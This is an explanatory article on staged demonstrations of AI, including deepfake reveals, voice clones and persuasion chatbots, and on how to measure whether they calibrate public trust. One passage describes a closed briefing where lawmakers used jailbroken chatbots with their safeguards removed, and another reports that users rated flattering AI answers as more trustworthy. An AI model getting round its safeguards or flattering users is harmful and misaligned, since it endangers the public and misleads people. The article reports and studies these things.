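# Public demonstrations of AI capabilities and their effect on trust

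## What public demonstrations of AI are, and what they are meant to do

A public demonstration of AI is a staged showing of something an AI system can do, meant to change what an audience believes about AI. Researchers, campaigners, broadcasters, governments and AI companies all stage them. For example, a television programme fools its viewers with an artificial presenter and then tells them, or a non-profit shows legislative staff a clone of a politician's voice. The organisers hope that audiences will become better at judging recordings, chatbots and experts. Demonstrations may help people trust more accurately, but they may only make people trust less. These two effects are easy to confuse in a survey, because people report more doubt in both cases.

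### What the audience goes through

People can learn the same fact, for example that software can imitate a face, in quite different ways. The audience's experience probably matters most for the effect on trust.

Some public demonstrations show people a fake and then tell them it was fake. Channel 4, a British broadcaster, did this on 20 October 2025 in an edition of its current-affairs series *Dispatches* about AI and jobs. The presenter appeared throughout, apparently reporting from several locations, and told viewers in the closing moments that AI had generated the presenter's face, voice and movements. The reveal is the moment when the audience learns that AI made or steered what it saw or heard. The footage was a deepfake, which is video, audio or an image that someone has made or altered with AI so that it appears to record something that did not happen.

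A simpler method is to tell people that convincing fakes exist. This forewarning comes before any particular recording and doesn't teach people how to spot a fake. CivAI, an American non-profit that builds AI demonstrations, took part in a local television segment of this kind in February 2026. According to the summary on CivAI's *Press* page, within a year it may be impossible to tell from a video's content alone whether AI generated it. A warning alone shows the audience nothing, so it is a borderline case of a demonstration, but it is a useful comparison. If it affects people as much as an elaborate fake does, staging the fake adds little.

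People can also try a tool for themselves. CivAI's Deepfake Sandbox, which the group launched in July 2024, lets visitors make a deepfake of themselves in a few seconds.

A chatbot can also try to persuade people. David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues instructed chatbots to change voters' minds about presidential candidates. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with a chatbot that promoted one side or the other, then measured any change in opinions and voting intentions. In one version, according to Scientific American, more than 2,000 American adults rated their candidate preference on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers wanted to measure persuasion, not to teach participants about it, but the same conversation becomes a demonstration once someone tells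 the participant what the chatbot was trying to do and how far it succeeded.

Finally, some demonstrations show dangerous abilities in closed briefings. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) describes a closed-door session in April 2026 where members of the US House of Representatives typed requests into "jailbroken" chatbots, which lack their built-in safety guardrails. This was a dangerous-capability demonstration, one that shows an AI system can help to cause serious harm.

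The audience's role varies across these demonstrations. Viewers of the *Dispatches* programme were the targets of the trick, and those who fell for it learned something about their own judgement. Someone who makes a deepfake in the Sandbox, or asks a chatbot for an attack plan, plays the attacker and learns what the tool can do, but may remain just as confident of being able to spot a fake.

### Calibrated trust

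Judging whether demonstrations improve trust requires a standard for good trust, and the usual standard comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, for lack of time or because switching it on is too much trouble.

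Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. When trust exceeds the system's capability, which Lee and See call overtrust, people rely on the machine in situations it cannot handle. Their examples are an Airbus A320 whose pilots left the autopilot in charge as it flew them into a crash, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground. When trust falls short of capability, people reject a machine that would have served them well, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Lee and See call this second error "distrust", but "undertrust" is clearer, because distrusting an unreliable source is not a mistake.

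The review also uses the terms resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates more capable systems from less capable ones. When resolution is poor, large differences in reliability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. If one video in ten on a website is fake, a visitor who gives every video a 90 per cent chance of being real is right on average but has no resolution. A demonstration that lowers the visitor's estimate to 70 per cent for every video makes the estimates less accurate on average without improving resolution, though the visitor may well feel better informed. Researchers who test people on real and fake items therefore measure d′, the ability to tell them apart, separately from c, the amount of suspicion a person needs before calling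 something fake.

The evidence in Lee and See's review suggests that wary people are, if anything, less safe than trusting ones. People with a strong general tendency to trust were no more gullible than others, and in one study they were better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. In an experiment with automation of constant reliability, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4 per cent of the machine's failures, against 18.7 per cent for those who scored low. These are old findings from particular laboratory tasks, and Lee and See called the last one unexpected. Still, they make it hard to assume, without further evidence, that people judge more accurately when their trust falls.

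The framework has to be adapted somewhat to cover deepfakes. An autopilot has a measurable track record, but a video does not act on anyone's behalf, and its reliability depends only on where it came from and how many fakes circulate in the same place. Calibrated trust in recordings therefore has to mean high trust in those from reliable sources and low trust in those from unreliable ones, and most viewers have only a rough idea of which sources are reliable.

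### Scepticism and cynicism

Media researchers make a related distinction between sceptics, who ask for evidence and can accept it, and cynics, who have already rejected the source. *Constructive Skepticism, Dysfunctional Cynicism* (Quiring, Ziegele and colleagues, 2021) treats scepticism as a critical appraisal of how competently journalists work, and cynicism as the belief that they mean to deceive. For example, "I think the media sometimes exaggerate facts" is sceptical, while "I think the media manipulate public opinion" is cynical. In the paper's representative survey of Germans, scepticism went with higher trust in the media and cynicism with lower trust. This shows that critical attitudes and low trust need not go together, but a survey of this kind cannot show that teaching people to be sceptical would raise their trust.

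*Media cynicism, media skepticism and automatic media trust* objects to measuring cynicism and scepticism on separate scales, because a person could then score high on both, which seems illogical. It instead places these attitudes on a single line from automatic rejection to automatic trust. Sceptics are somewhere in the middle, and only they have to read a story before deciding whether to trust it. The paper therefore sets out to test whether cynics get through news stories faster and whether sceptics' trust varies more from story to story. The second test is close to what Lee and See call resolution, and it seems a better guide to scepticism than asking people whether they are sceptical.

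Self-described scepticism may do little to protect people from false beliefs. Tamar Wilner and two co-authors surveyed more than 1,000 people about their attitudes to news and their belief in a set of true and false statements about COVID-19 and politics. According to the University of Kansas' *Study finds people more cynical toward news more likely to believe misinformation*, cynical respondents and those with high trust in the media were both more inclined to believe falsehoods. Scepticism, which the survey measured with statements such as "I think about a news source before I believe", had no significant relationship with false belief. These results are correlations, but they are consistent with the idea that people can go wrong by trusting either too little or too much. They also suggest a problem with staging demonstrations to make people "more sceptical", because a startling fake mainly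 encourages people to want evidence rather than teaching them how to weigh it.

### Trust in what?

People can trust or distrust at least three things here: recordings and news, AI systems (such as a chatbot that gives advice), and the people and institutions that speak about AI. The last group includes scientists, companies, officials, campaigners, and a broadcaster that has just tricked its audience.

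A person's trust in one thing can change without affecting their trust in another. Lee and See found no reliable relationship in the literature between a person's general trust in people and institutions and their trust in a specific partner. Even trust in a supervisor and trust in the supervisor's organisation have different bases. So a viewer of the *Dispatches* programme might come away doubting online video, thinking no differently about chatbots, and respecting Channel 4 more for admitting what it had done, or less for doing it.

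The desirable direction of change also differs among the three. There is good reason to worry that people trust chatbots too much. Schneier's *AI Chatbots and Trust* discusses a study in which participants rated flattering answers from AI models as more trustworthy than balanced ones and could not tell the two apart. A demonstration that made such people warier of chatbots would be useful, but it would do harm if it made them equally wary of a competent newspaper. Most studies measure only one of the three, and a fall in that one is little evidence of a change in the others.

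### The makers' case

CivAI demonstrates AI capabilities with live software instead of research papers. Two software engineers, Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, founded the group after ChatGPT arrived, and it has given more than 100 briefings to government bodies and civil society organisations. CivAI says it wants people to grasp what AI can do "and make better decisions because of it", which includes holding developers responsible for the harm they cause and finding uses that improve lives. Its stated goal is therefore to help people judge both the risks and the benefits of AI accurately, rather than simply to alarm them.

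One argument for demonstrations is that people are harder to deceive when they know what AI can do. "A big part of not falling for this stuff is just knowing what's possible," Hansen said in January 2024 in Government Technology's *Nonprofit Aims to Help Govt Consider Risks of Generative AI*. Another is that the experience has to be personal, which is why CivAI clones the voices and faces of its own audience. Hansen said in the Hermiston Herald's *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo* that a demonstration "hits qualitatively differently" when it is personalised and people can interact with it. Officials who attend such events tend to agree. NCITE (2026), the counterterrorism research centre behind the briefings in Congress, quotes Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, as saying "Seeing is believing." He said that typing in an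 attack plan and seeing the response affects a member of Congress in a way that a written briefing cannot.

CivAI's founders have also presented the work as neutral. In May 2025, in Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, they described it as "foundational education" and did not pitch particular policies to lawmakers. The organisation has taken some policy positions, however. Its press page lists a call for an independent regulator in October 2025 and an opinion article in August 2026 supporting policies on powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is not improper, but an audience deciding how far to trust the demonstration should know that CivAI has policy views.

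So far, the makers can point mostly to testimony. Josh Lowenthal, the California assembly member who lent his likeness to a CivAI presentation, called it "a wake-up call". Michael Moore, the information security chief at the Arizona secretary of state's office, showed CivAI's material to election officials and reported that many more people now say "Oh wow, I really get it now". These reactions show that the demonstrations make an impression, but someone who came away with an exaggerated idea of AI would very likely say the same things.

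### Three objections

The most familiar objection to demonstrations is that they breed cynicism, lowering trust in true and false material alike. Louisa Compton, Channel 4's head of news and current affairs, called the artificial presenter a reminder of how easy it is to fool audiences "with content they have no way of verifying". If that is right, looking harder will not help, and viewers who accept the lesson can either rely more on who published a recording or doubt everything. The programme was meant to encourage reliance on the publisher, but *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) gives some reason to fear that viewers will doubt everything. In the study, 2,005 people in the United Kingdom watched different cuts of a well-known 2018 deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive cuts did not mislead significantly more people, but they left more people uncertain, and those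 who were uncertain reported lower trust in news on social media. The study measured no other kind of trust, and some of the drop may have been justified, given the unreliable material that circulates there.

Lessons about fakes do not seem bound to reduce trust in real pictures, however. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, from 2025, reports that brief tips about specific visual flaws helped people recognise AI-made images without making them more doubtful of authentic ones. The participants judged still images of everyday scenes, which is a narrower task than judging the news, and the tips will become less useful as image generators improve.

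A second worry is that demonstrations could help liars. Once everybody knows that convincing fakes are possible, a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake and hope to be believed. This benefit is known as the liar's dividend. The audience only has to find the excuse plausible in that one case, so a demonstration could help the liar without lowering average trust.

Public demonstrations can also inform attackers. The risk that spreading true information will cause harm is called an information hazard, and the makers plainly take it seriously. According to the page for CivAI's *Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats*, those demonstrations are not public, "to prevent any possibility of misuse", and only approved organisations may see them. At the April 2026 session in Congress, the presenters concealed the names of the models. A finished demonstration shows attackers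 that combining existing tools is worth the work, even if, as is usually argued, they already have those tools. Hiregowdara has said that CivAI trained no models of its own and was only "stringing together publicly available stuff". Restricting access reduces the danger, but everyone who is not admitted then has to take the word of those who were.

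## How calibrated trust is measured

To find out whether a demonstration of deepfakes has made viewers' trust better calibrated, researchers have to show them real clips as well as fakes and count how many of the real ones they reject. Viewers may catch more fakes after the demonstration without having learned anything from it, because someone who calls every clip fake catches every fake.

Some researchers have left out honest statements when testing whether people can spot manipulation. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) describes an experiment with short videos about manipulative techniques such as the false dichotomy. People who had watched a video were better at naming the technique in a manipulative statement. But without honest statements, the experiment could not show whether the viewers had also begun to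 see manipulation where there was none.

### Discrimination and threshold

The measures of discrimination (d′) and threshold (c) come from signal detection theory, which psychologists routinely use to study memory. Researchers who apply it to deepfakes assume that every clip arouses some suspicion in the viewer. Fakes arouse more suspicion on average than real clips, but some fakes look fine and some real clips look odd. The viewer sets a threshold and calls everything above it fake.

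The calculation starts from two proportions. H, the hit rate, is the share of fakes that the viewer calls fake. F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of real clips that the viewer calls fake. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

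Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average fake and the average real clip on the viewer's scale of suspicion, measured in standard deviations. A viewer who is guessing has a d′ of 0. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the two averages. When c is 0, the viewer rejects real clips at the same rate as they accept fakes. The viewer needs more suspicion to call a clip fake when c is positive, and less when it is negative. Some papers, such as *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, count real items rather than fakes as the signal. That leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so readers have to check which convention a paper uses.

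For example, a viewer might label 60 per cent of fake clips and 10 per cent of real clips as fake. The z values are 0.25 and −1.28, which gives a d′ of about 1.53 and a c of about 0.51. If this viewer watches 1,000 clips, of which 50 are fake, they miss 20 fakes and mislabel 95 real clips, for a total of 115 errors.

Suppose a warning only lowers the viewer's threshold, raising H to 80 per cent. Because d′ is still 1.53, F also rises, to about 24.4 per cent. The viewer misses only 10 fakes but rejects about 232 real clips, so total errors more than double, to about 242. Training that raised H to 80 per cent and kept F at 10 per cent would raise d′ to 2.12 and reduce total errors to 105. A researcher who counted only the fakes caught would give the warning and the training the same score.

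The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of items in a setting that are fake. The table gives the number of errors per 1,000 clips at three base rates.

| Viewer | 5% fake | 25% fake | 50% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (H = 60%, F = 10%) | 115 | 175 | 250 |
| Lower threshold only (H = 80%, F = 24%) | 242 | 233 | 222 |
| Better discrimination (H = 80%, F = 10%) | 105 | 125 | 150 |
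| Calls everything real | 50 | 250 | 500 |
| Calls everything fake | 950 | 750 | 500 |

If half the clips are fake, the extra suspicion reduces errors from 250 to about 222. For this viewer, it begins to help once about 42 per cent are fake.

In the table, a viewer who believes everything makes fewer errors than the trained viewer when only 5 per cent of clips are fake. But some errors do more harm than others, so they should be weighed as well as counted. An election official who receives a recording of a candidate should not believe it automatically, because acting on a fake could do far more harm than spending an hour checking a genuine recording. At a base rate of 5 per cent, the lower threshold catches 10 more fakes but rejects about 137 more real clips, so it is worth using only if missing a fake is at least 14 times as bad as rejecting a real clip. At a base rate of 25 per cent, missing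 a fake need only be about twice as bad.

The theory also gives a formula for the best threshold: c = ln[k(1 − p)/p]/d′, where ln is the natural logarithm, p is the base rate, and k is the harm of rejecting a real clip divided by the harm of missing a fake. If both errors are equally harmful, the base rate is 5 per cent and d′ is 1.53, the best threshold is about 1.9. A viewer using it would catch only one fake in eight and make about 47 errors per 1,000 clips, slightly fewer than the 50 made by someone who believes everything. So where fakes are rare, people who are poor at spotting them do best to trust nearly everything, unless missing a fake would do much more harm than rejecting a real clip.

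### Discernment can rise when discrimination does not

Many studies of news report "discernment" instead of d′. This usually means the average belief in true items minus the average belief in false ones, although some papers use the word for d′ itself. The difference is easier to calculate than d′, but it also changes when the threshold does. The viewer in the example starts by believing 90 per cent of real clips and 40 per cent of fakes, a difference of 50 points. After the warning, the viewer believes about 76 per cent of real clips and 20 per cent of fakes, a difference of 56 points. Discernment has improved although d′ is unchanged, and if 5 per cent of clips are fake, the viewer now makes more than twice as many errors.

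Rating scales make the problem worse because people can change how they use the numbers without changing their minds about what they are rating. Higham did this when marking student essays. The average mark in Canada was about 70 per cent, which is a first-class mark in Britain, so after moving there Higham re-marked a batch of essays to bring the average down to about 62, with no change of opinion about the essays. People who rate headlines from 1 to 7 can shift their ratings in the same way.

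Higham and colleagues modelled people rating true and false news on a seven-point scale. They fixed the real distance between the two kinds of news at one standard deviation, so the modelled raters were equally able to tell true from false in every case. The difference in mean ratings still changed with how the raters used the scale. It was 0.997 when they spread their answers across the scale, 1.184 when they demanded more evidence before giving a high rating, and 2.180 when they gave mostly 1s and 7s.

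The paper recommends the area under the curve, or AUC, which uses only the order in which a person ranks the items. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 50 per cent and a perfect ranking scores 100 per cent. AUC varied by only about two percentage points across the three modelled cases.

The choice of measure has changed the conclusion about at least one real intervention, *Bad News*, an online game intended to make players resistant to false news. Its developers found that players' ratings of false posts fell further than their ratings of true ones, and concluded that discernment had improved. When Higham and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that discernment measured by AUC had barely changed (0.82 before the game and 0.83 after), while players had become clearly more reluctant to rate anything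 as reliable.

The two measures can also disagree in the opposite way, with clearer evidence of a change in AUC than in the difference in mean ratings. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 749 American participants a briefing on common persuasion strategies. The difference in mean ratings was 0.23 points larger in the briefed group than in a group with no briefing, which could easily be chance (p = .39). AUC rose from 76 to 80 per cent, which was just significant (p = .047). The researchers had chosen the difference in ratings as their main outcome in advance and call the AUC result only "nominally significant", so the AUC result is weak evidence that the briefing worked for claims in general.

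A claim that an intervention caused no cynicism needs its own test, since a small study may fail to detect a fall in trust. Guo and colleagues decided in advance the largest change in belief in true claims that they would regard as negligible, then tested whether the actual change was within that limit, and found that it was for every briefing.

### Most tests contain too many fakes

Researchers need enough fakes to measure H, so they include a far higher share than most people encounter. In *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025), 897 Canadian adults saw four real and four AI-made news items. About half the images in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) were fake. Guo and colleagues' participants saw 13 false claims and 7 true ones.

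A high share of fakes in a test distorts overall accuracy, the easiest figure to publicize, but does not by itself distort d′, which is calculated from H and F separately. When half the test items are fake, becoming slightly more suspicious can raise a person's score even if it would lead to more mistakes in everyday life, where fakes are rarer. Publishing H and F separately avoids this problem because readers can recalculate accuracy for whatever share of fakes they think is realistic. Kamali and colleagues published both, which showed that most of the improvement after training was on real images.

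Short tests also make individual scores unstable. A person who catches all four fakes in Tulin and colleagues' test has an H of 100 per cent, for which z is infinite. The researchers adjusted such scores by 0.01, a common correction, which gives a z(H) of 2.33. A viewer who catches three of the four has a z(H) of 0.67, so a single lucky guess can greatly change an individual's d′. Averages over hundreds of people are much more stable.

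The choice of items matters too, since d′ depends on the fakes as well as on the viewer. The average d′ in *Echoes of Doubt* was only 0.15, and the average c was −0.16. Someone with exactly those scores would call about 59 per cent of the fakes and 53 per cent of the real items fake, which is close to guessing. But the researchers had pretested the items to avoid any that were too easy or too hard, so the average d′ is weak evidence of how well the same people would detect the fakes they actually meet.

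### Where people start

The largest body of evidence concerns news, mostly headlines, rather than deepfakes. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 papers, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People were fairly good at telling true news from false news. They rated true news as more accurate in 298 of the 303 results, and the average difference was 1.12 standard deviations.

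People's mistakes in judging news leaned slightly towards doubt. Pfänder and Altay compared how far people's ratings of true news fell short of full belief with how far their ratings of false news fell short of full disbelief. On average, the error on true news was 0.32 standard deviations larger. The lean towards doubt was stronger for headlines with pictures than for plain text, and much stronger for news that went against a person's politics. Among the participants whose individual answers were available, 59 per cent leaned towards doubt and 35 per cent towards belief.

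Pfänder and Altay also use two imaginary studies to illustrate why a difference score is not enough. People believe 50 per cent of true news and 20 per cent of false news in the first study, and 80 per cent and 50 per cent in the second. Both have the same discernment, 30 points, and the same d′. But if 5 per cent of 1,000 stories are false, the more doubtful group makes 485 errors and the more trusting group makes 215.

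Whether people lean towards doubt depends on how researchers choose the news stories. Nearly all the studies took their false stories from fact-checking websites, which may favour claims that are notable or plainly wrong. Three papers instead collected headlines automatically as outlets published them, and their participants were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards belief. Participants also knew they were judging accuracy, which may have made them more careful and suspicious than they are when scrolling through a feed.

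The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* summarises *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 31 American experiments that separates discrimination from response bias in 256,337 individual judgements. Older adults, Democrats and people with stronger analytical skills were better at telling true news from false. A demonstration aimed at older people because they are assumed to be the easiest to fool may therefore have the wrong audience, at least for news headlines.

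### Is false material rare enough for doubt to be the bigger problem?

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, argue that it is. They collected estimates of the share of people's news that comes from unreliable sources, which ranged from 0.1 per cent in Britain to 6 per cent in one American study, and used a rough figure of 5 per cent. They built a simulation that scores a population by the share of news that is reliable and accepted, minus the share that is unreliable and accepted. In the baseline, people accept 60 per cent of reliable news and 30 per cent of misinformation.

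The score is then 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 30, or 55.5 points. An intervention that stopped people from accepting any misinformation would add 1.5 points. According to Acerbi and colleagues, raising the acceptance of reliable news from 60 to 61 per cent does as much good. With the same figures, the rise needed appears to be about 1.6 points, but the argument still holds. A demonstration that stopped people from accepting any misinformation could lose that whole benefit if it also made them even slightly less willing to believe reliable news.

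One objection is that the model treats all errors alike, while a few false stories may do enormous damage. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a true story could counter each false one, so the benefit of believing the truth would be just as large. This reply seems too simple, because a faked recording released the night before an election may do its damage before anyone publishes a correction. Acerbi and colleagues also accept that misinformation may be rare because of efforts to fight it, and that their figures come from richer countries and leave out group chats and people's own posts.

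The 5 per cent figure is also old, since the studies behind it cover 2016 to 2021. Newer estimates are higher, though they measure different things. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) sampled posts from October 2025 in four European countries on five contested topics, including health, migration and the war in Ukraine. The sample favoured posts with many views, to reflect what people see. Professional fact-checkers judged about 25 per cent of the TikTok posts false or misleading, compared with 15 per cent on Facebook, 12 per cent on YouTube and 1 per cent on LinkedIn. AI had generated about a quarter of the misleading TikTok posts, or roughly 6 per cent of the TikTok sample.

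These figures don't describe anyone's whole feed, because half of the search terms were ambiguous or typical of misinformation and most people also watch videos on unrelated subjects. Still, if 25 per cent of what someone sees on a topic is false, acceptance of true material would have to rise by 10 points to match the benefit of rejecting all the false material. Acerbi and colleagues' conclusion is much less secure where false material is that common.

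Deepfakes are also fairly common in searches for contested subjects. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used keywords connected with risks such as election interference to collect posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and examined 400 of them. They found deepfakes in 43, or 11 per cent, and only 14 of those carried a label from the platform. The true number may be higher, because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation, and even experts can miss AI content. In the wider set of 500 posts they checked, five in which they had found no clear signs carried an AI label.

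Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that AI had written or edited text on about 24 per cent of web pages by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. They used software detectors and corrected for false alarms and misses, partly by running the detectors on pages from before 2022, when nearly every alarm had to be false. The share was 27.5 per cent on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6 per cent on the most central ones.

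That 24 per cent measures how much of the web involves AI, not how much of it is deceptive. A roofing company that uses a chatbot to describe its services is probably not lying, and a person can write a false article without AI. People who learn the figure and conclude that a quarter of the web is false become less well calibrated. The same confusion can spoil a test, because asking "Did AI make this picture?" measures something different from asking "Did this event happen?", the question Tulin and colleagues put to their participants.

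Even at a base rate of 25 per cent, lowering the threshold would raise the number of errors in the 1,000-clip example from 175 to 233. This would be worthwhile only if missing a fake was more than twice as bad as rejecting a real clip, so a uniform increase in suspicion is hard to justify for most purposes. Calibrated trust in recordings depends on their source, so an experiment that removes the source and shows every item in the same format cannot detect whether people have learned to consider it.

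## Fooling people and then revealing the trick

In April 2018 the news site BuzzFeed published a video in which Barack Obama appeared to call Donald Trump a "dipshit". For the first 35 seconds viewers saw only Obama, in what looked like the Oval Office. The screen then split to show the comedian and director Jordan Peele speaking the same words. Peele was imitating Obama's voice, and a production team had used AI to make Obama's face copy Peele's. The video ended with a warning about deepfakes. It drew about 15 million views on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter.

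A demonstration like this works only if people take the fake seriously, accept the reveal, and remember the lesson until they meet a real deception. Researchers have used deepfakes to study whether people believe a fake and accept the reveal, usually over minutes or days. The best evidence on whether the lesson lasts comes from employers who send their staff fake scam emails and then tell those who fall for them that it was a test.

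### Belief and doubt in the Obama experiment

Vaccari and Chadwick used the Obama video in their 2020 experiment partly because they could easily cut it into pieces that gave viewers very different information. They randomly assigned their 2,005 British participants to one of three versions. The shortest lasted four seconds and contained only the insult. The second lasted 26 seconds and included the fake Obama's remark that enemies can make anyone appear to say anything, but it stopped before Peele appeared. The third was the full 70-second video, including the reveal.

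Everyone then answered the question "Did Barack Obama ever call Donald Trump a 'dipshit'?" Vaccari and Chadwick counted "yes" as a sign that the video had deceived the person and "I don't know" as a sign of uncertainty.

| Version | Viewers | Deceived ("yes") | Uncertain ("I don't know") | Correct ("no") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 653 | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| 26 seconds | 683 | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
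| Whole video with reveal | 669 | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% |

The differences in the "deceived" column are small enough to be due to chance. The reveal reduced uncertainty by eight to nine percentage points, and more people gave the correct answer. But about one in six of those who had seen Peele expose the trick still said Obama had used the insult.

The wording of the question may explain part of this. The question was whether Obama had "ever" used the word about Trump, so someone could disbelieve the video and still suspect that he had said it in private. The experiment also didn't include people who saw no video. If about 16 per cent of British adults would have answered "yes" without watching anything, the clips deceived hardly anyone.

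Without a control group that never saw the video, the experiment also cannot show whether people are better off watching the whole video than not seeing it at all. People who saw the whole video were less uncertain than people who saw a misleading piece of it, which is a good reason to show the reveal to anyone who has seen the fake.

The effect on trust was very small. Vaccari and Chadwick asked participants before and after the video how much they trusted news about politics on social media, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "a great deal". The misleading clips raised the share of uncertain people by 8.5 percentage points compared with the whole video. Uncertain people scored 0.175 lower on trust, after the researchers adjusted for how trusting they had been beforehand. Multiplying 0.085 by −0.175 gives the clips' indirect effect on trust through uncertainty, about −0.015, with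 a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.026 to −0.007. Any other effect of the clips on trust was indistinguishable from zero, so average trust was almost the same whether or not people saw the reveal.

The evidence linking uncertainty to trust is also weaker than the evidence that the video affected uncertainty. The researchers randomly assigned which video people saw, but they could not randomly assign who felt uncertain. A generally wary person might answer "I don't know" and also lose trust more easily. Writing for Good Authority, a political science site, Vaccari and Chadwick warned of a spiral in which uncertainty breeds distrust and distrust breeds cynicism. Their experiment provides modest evidence that uncertainty lowers trust, but it did not measure cynicism.

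People may be easier to fool now than they were with Peele's video, which showed a famously composed man delivering an improbable insult. Barari, Lucas and Munger made new deepfakes with a professional actor for *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* and found them about as credible as false claims in text or audio. More recently, Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) reported that Americans overwhelmingly failed to recognise synthetic videos. A demonstration today can probably fool far more of its audience than Peele's did, so more people will depend on the reveal to correct a false belief.

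### When the reveal goes missing

Vaccari and Chadwick begin their paper with a case in which people never saw the reveal. In the same month as the Obama video, what looked like security camera footage spread through India on WhatsApp. It showed children playing cricket in a street until two men on a motorbike seized one of the smallest and sped away. The footage caused panic about kidnappers, and over the next eight weeks mobs killed at least nine innocent people.

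The kidnapping was a scene from a Pakistani public education film about child abduction. Someone had cut out the part soon afterwards where one of the actors gets off the motorbike and holds up a sign telling viewers to look after their children.

The film was a deceive-then-reveal demonstration, although it involved no AI. Its makers wanted to frighten parents for a few seconds and then explain why, but they could not stop people from forwarding the frightening part without the explanation. Anyone with basic editing software can cut the reveal from a deepfake in the same way, and such software was all Vaccari and Chadwick needed to make their four-second clip. Research cited in *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann et al., 2025) suggests that most visual disinformation in circulation does not require advanced technology, so a demonstration can supply fake footage to people who could not have made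 it themselves.

The obvious precaution is to keep a label on the screen throughout. A label is harder to remove than a closing scene, though someone can still crop or blur it. But it reveals the trick from the start, so viewers who see it learn what the software can do but not how well they can spot a fake.

Demonstrators can also choose a fake that would do little harm if it spread without the reveal. The *Dispatches* programme kept its reveal for the closing moments, so almost any clip from it shows the artificial presenter without an explanation. If the reporting was accurate, though, such a clip misleads people mainly about whether the presenter exists. A faked kidnapping or a faked announcement that a polling station has closed would be much more dangerous. Demonstrators can restrict riskier material to a closed room, show it on their own equipment, and leave no copy behind.

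Making the fake absurd works less well. It protects people who see only a clip, but it also makes the fake easier to spot, and viewers who were never fooled may overestimate their ability to spot a plausible one.

### Trust in media after the reveal

Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2025), in *After Deception*, questioned the same people before and after a reveal. They gave 951 participants in Germany either a real item or a deepfake, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. After people learned that their item was fake, they rated media as less credible, whatever the format. Among those given a real item, ratings did not fall, so answering the same questions twice does not explain the drop.

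This result need not conflict with the Obama experiment, where the reveal reduced uncertainty, because a reveal can settle whether one recording is real and also make people doubt others. Vaccari and Chadwick asked about one claim, and compared people who saw the reveal with people a clip had left in doubt. Weikmann and colleagues asked about media in general, and compared people's answers with their earlier ones.

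One deepfake is poor evidence about media in general. The researchers chose the item, as the makers of a demonstration do, so a viewer learns almost nothing from it about how many deepfakes circulate elsewhere. Someone who thought deepfakes were impossible should become more careful after seeing one, but a large drop in trust would be hard to justify for someone who already knew about them. Because these were general ratings, they don't measure whether people would go on to judge real and fake recordings more accurately.

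The experiment also affected people's confidence in their ability to tell real media from fake, even if they had seen only real media. Perhaps being asked to think about deepfakes is enough to change how people rate themselves. A loss of confidence would not necessarily be bad, since the Canadians in Tulin and colleagues' test did little better than guessing.

Victims of actual fraud often react more strongly. *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, a qualitative study of people whom criminals targeted with deepfakes, describes confusion and damaged trust after many of the incidents. The victims more readily believed impersonations of people they knew moderately well, and checked them less often. CivAI's practice of cloning familiar voices therefore seems realistic. It may also be more upsetting than a fake of a former president, so presenters should allow time to talk about it afterwards.

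### Harm to the person in the fake

A viewer can accept that a video is fake and still think less of the person in it. Michael Hameleers and three co-authors tested this in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), they questioned more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021. Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivering an extreme speech against immigration.

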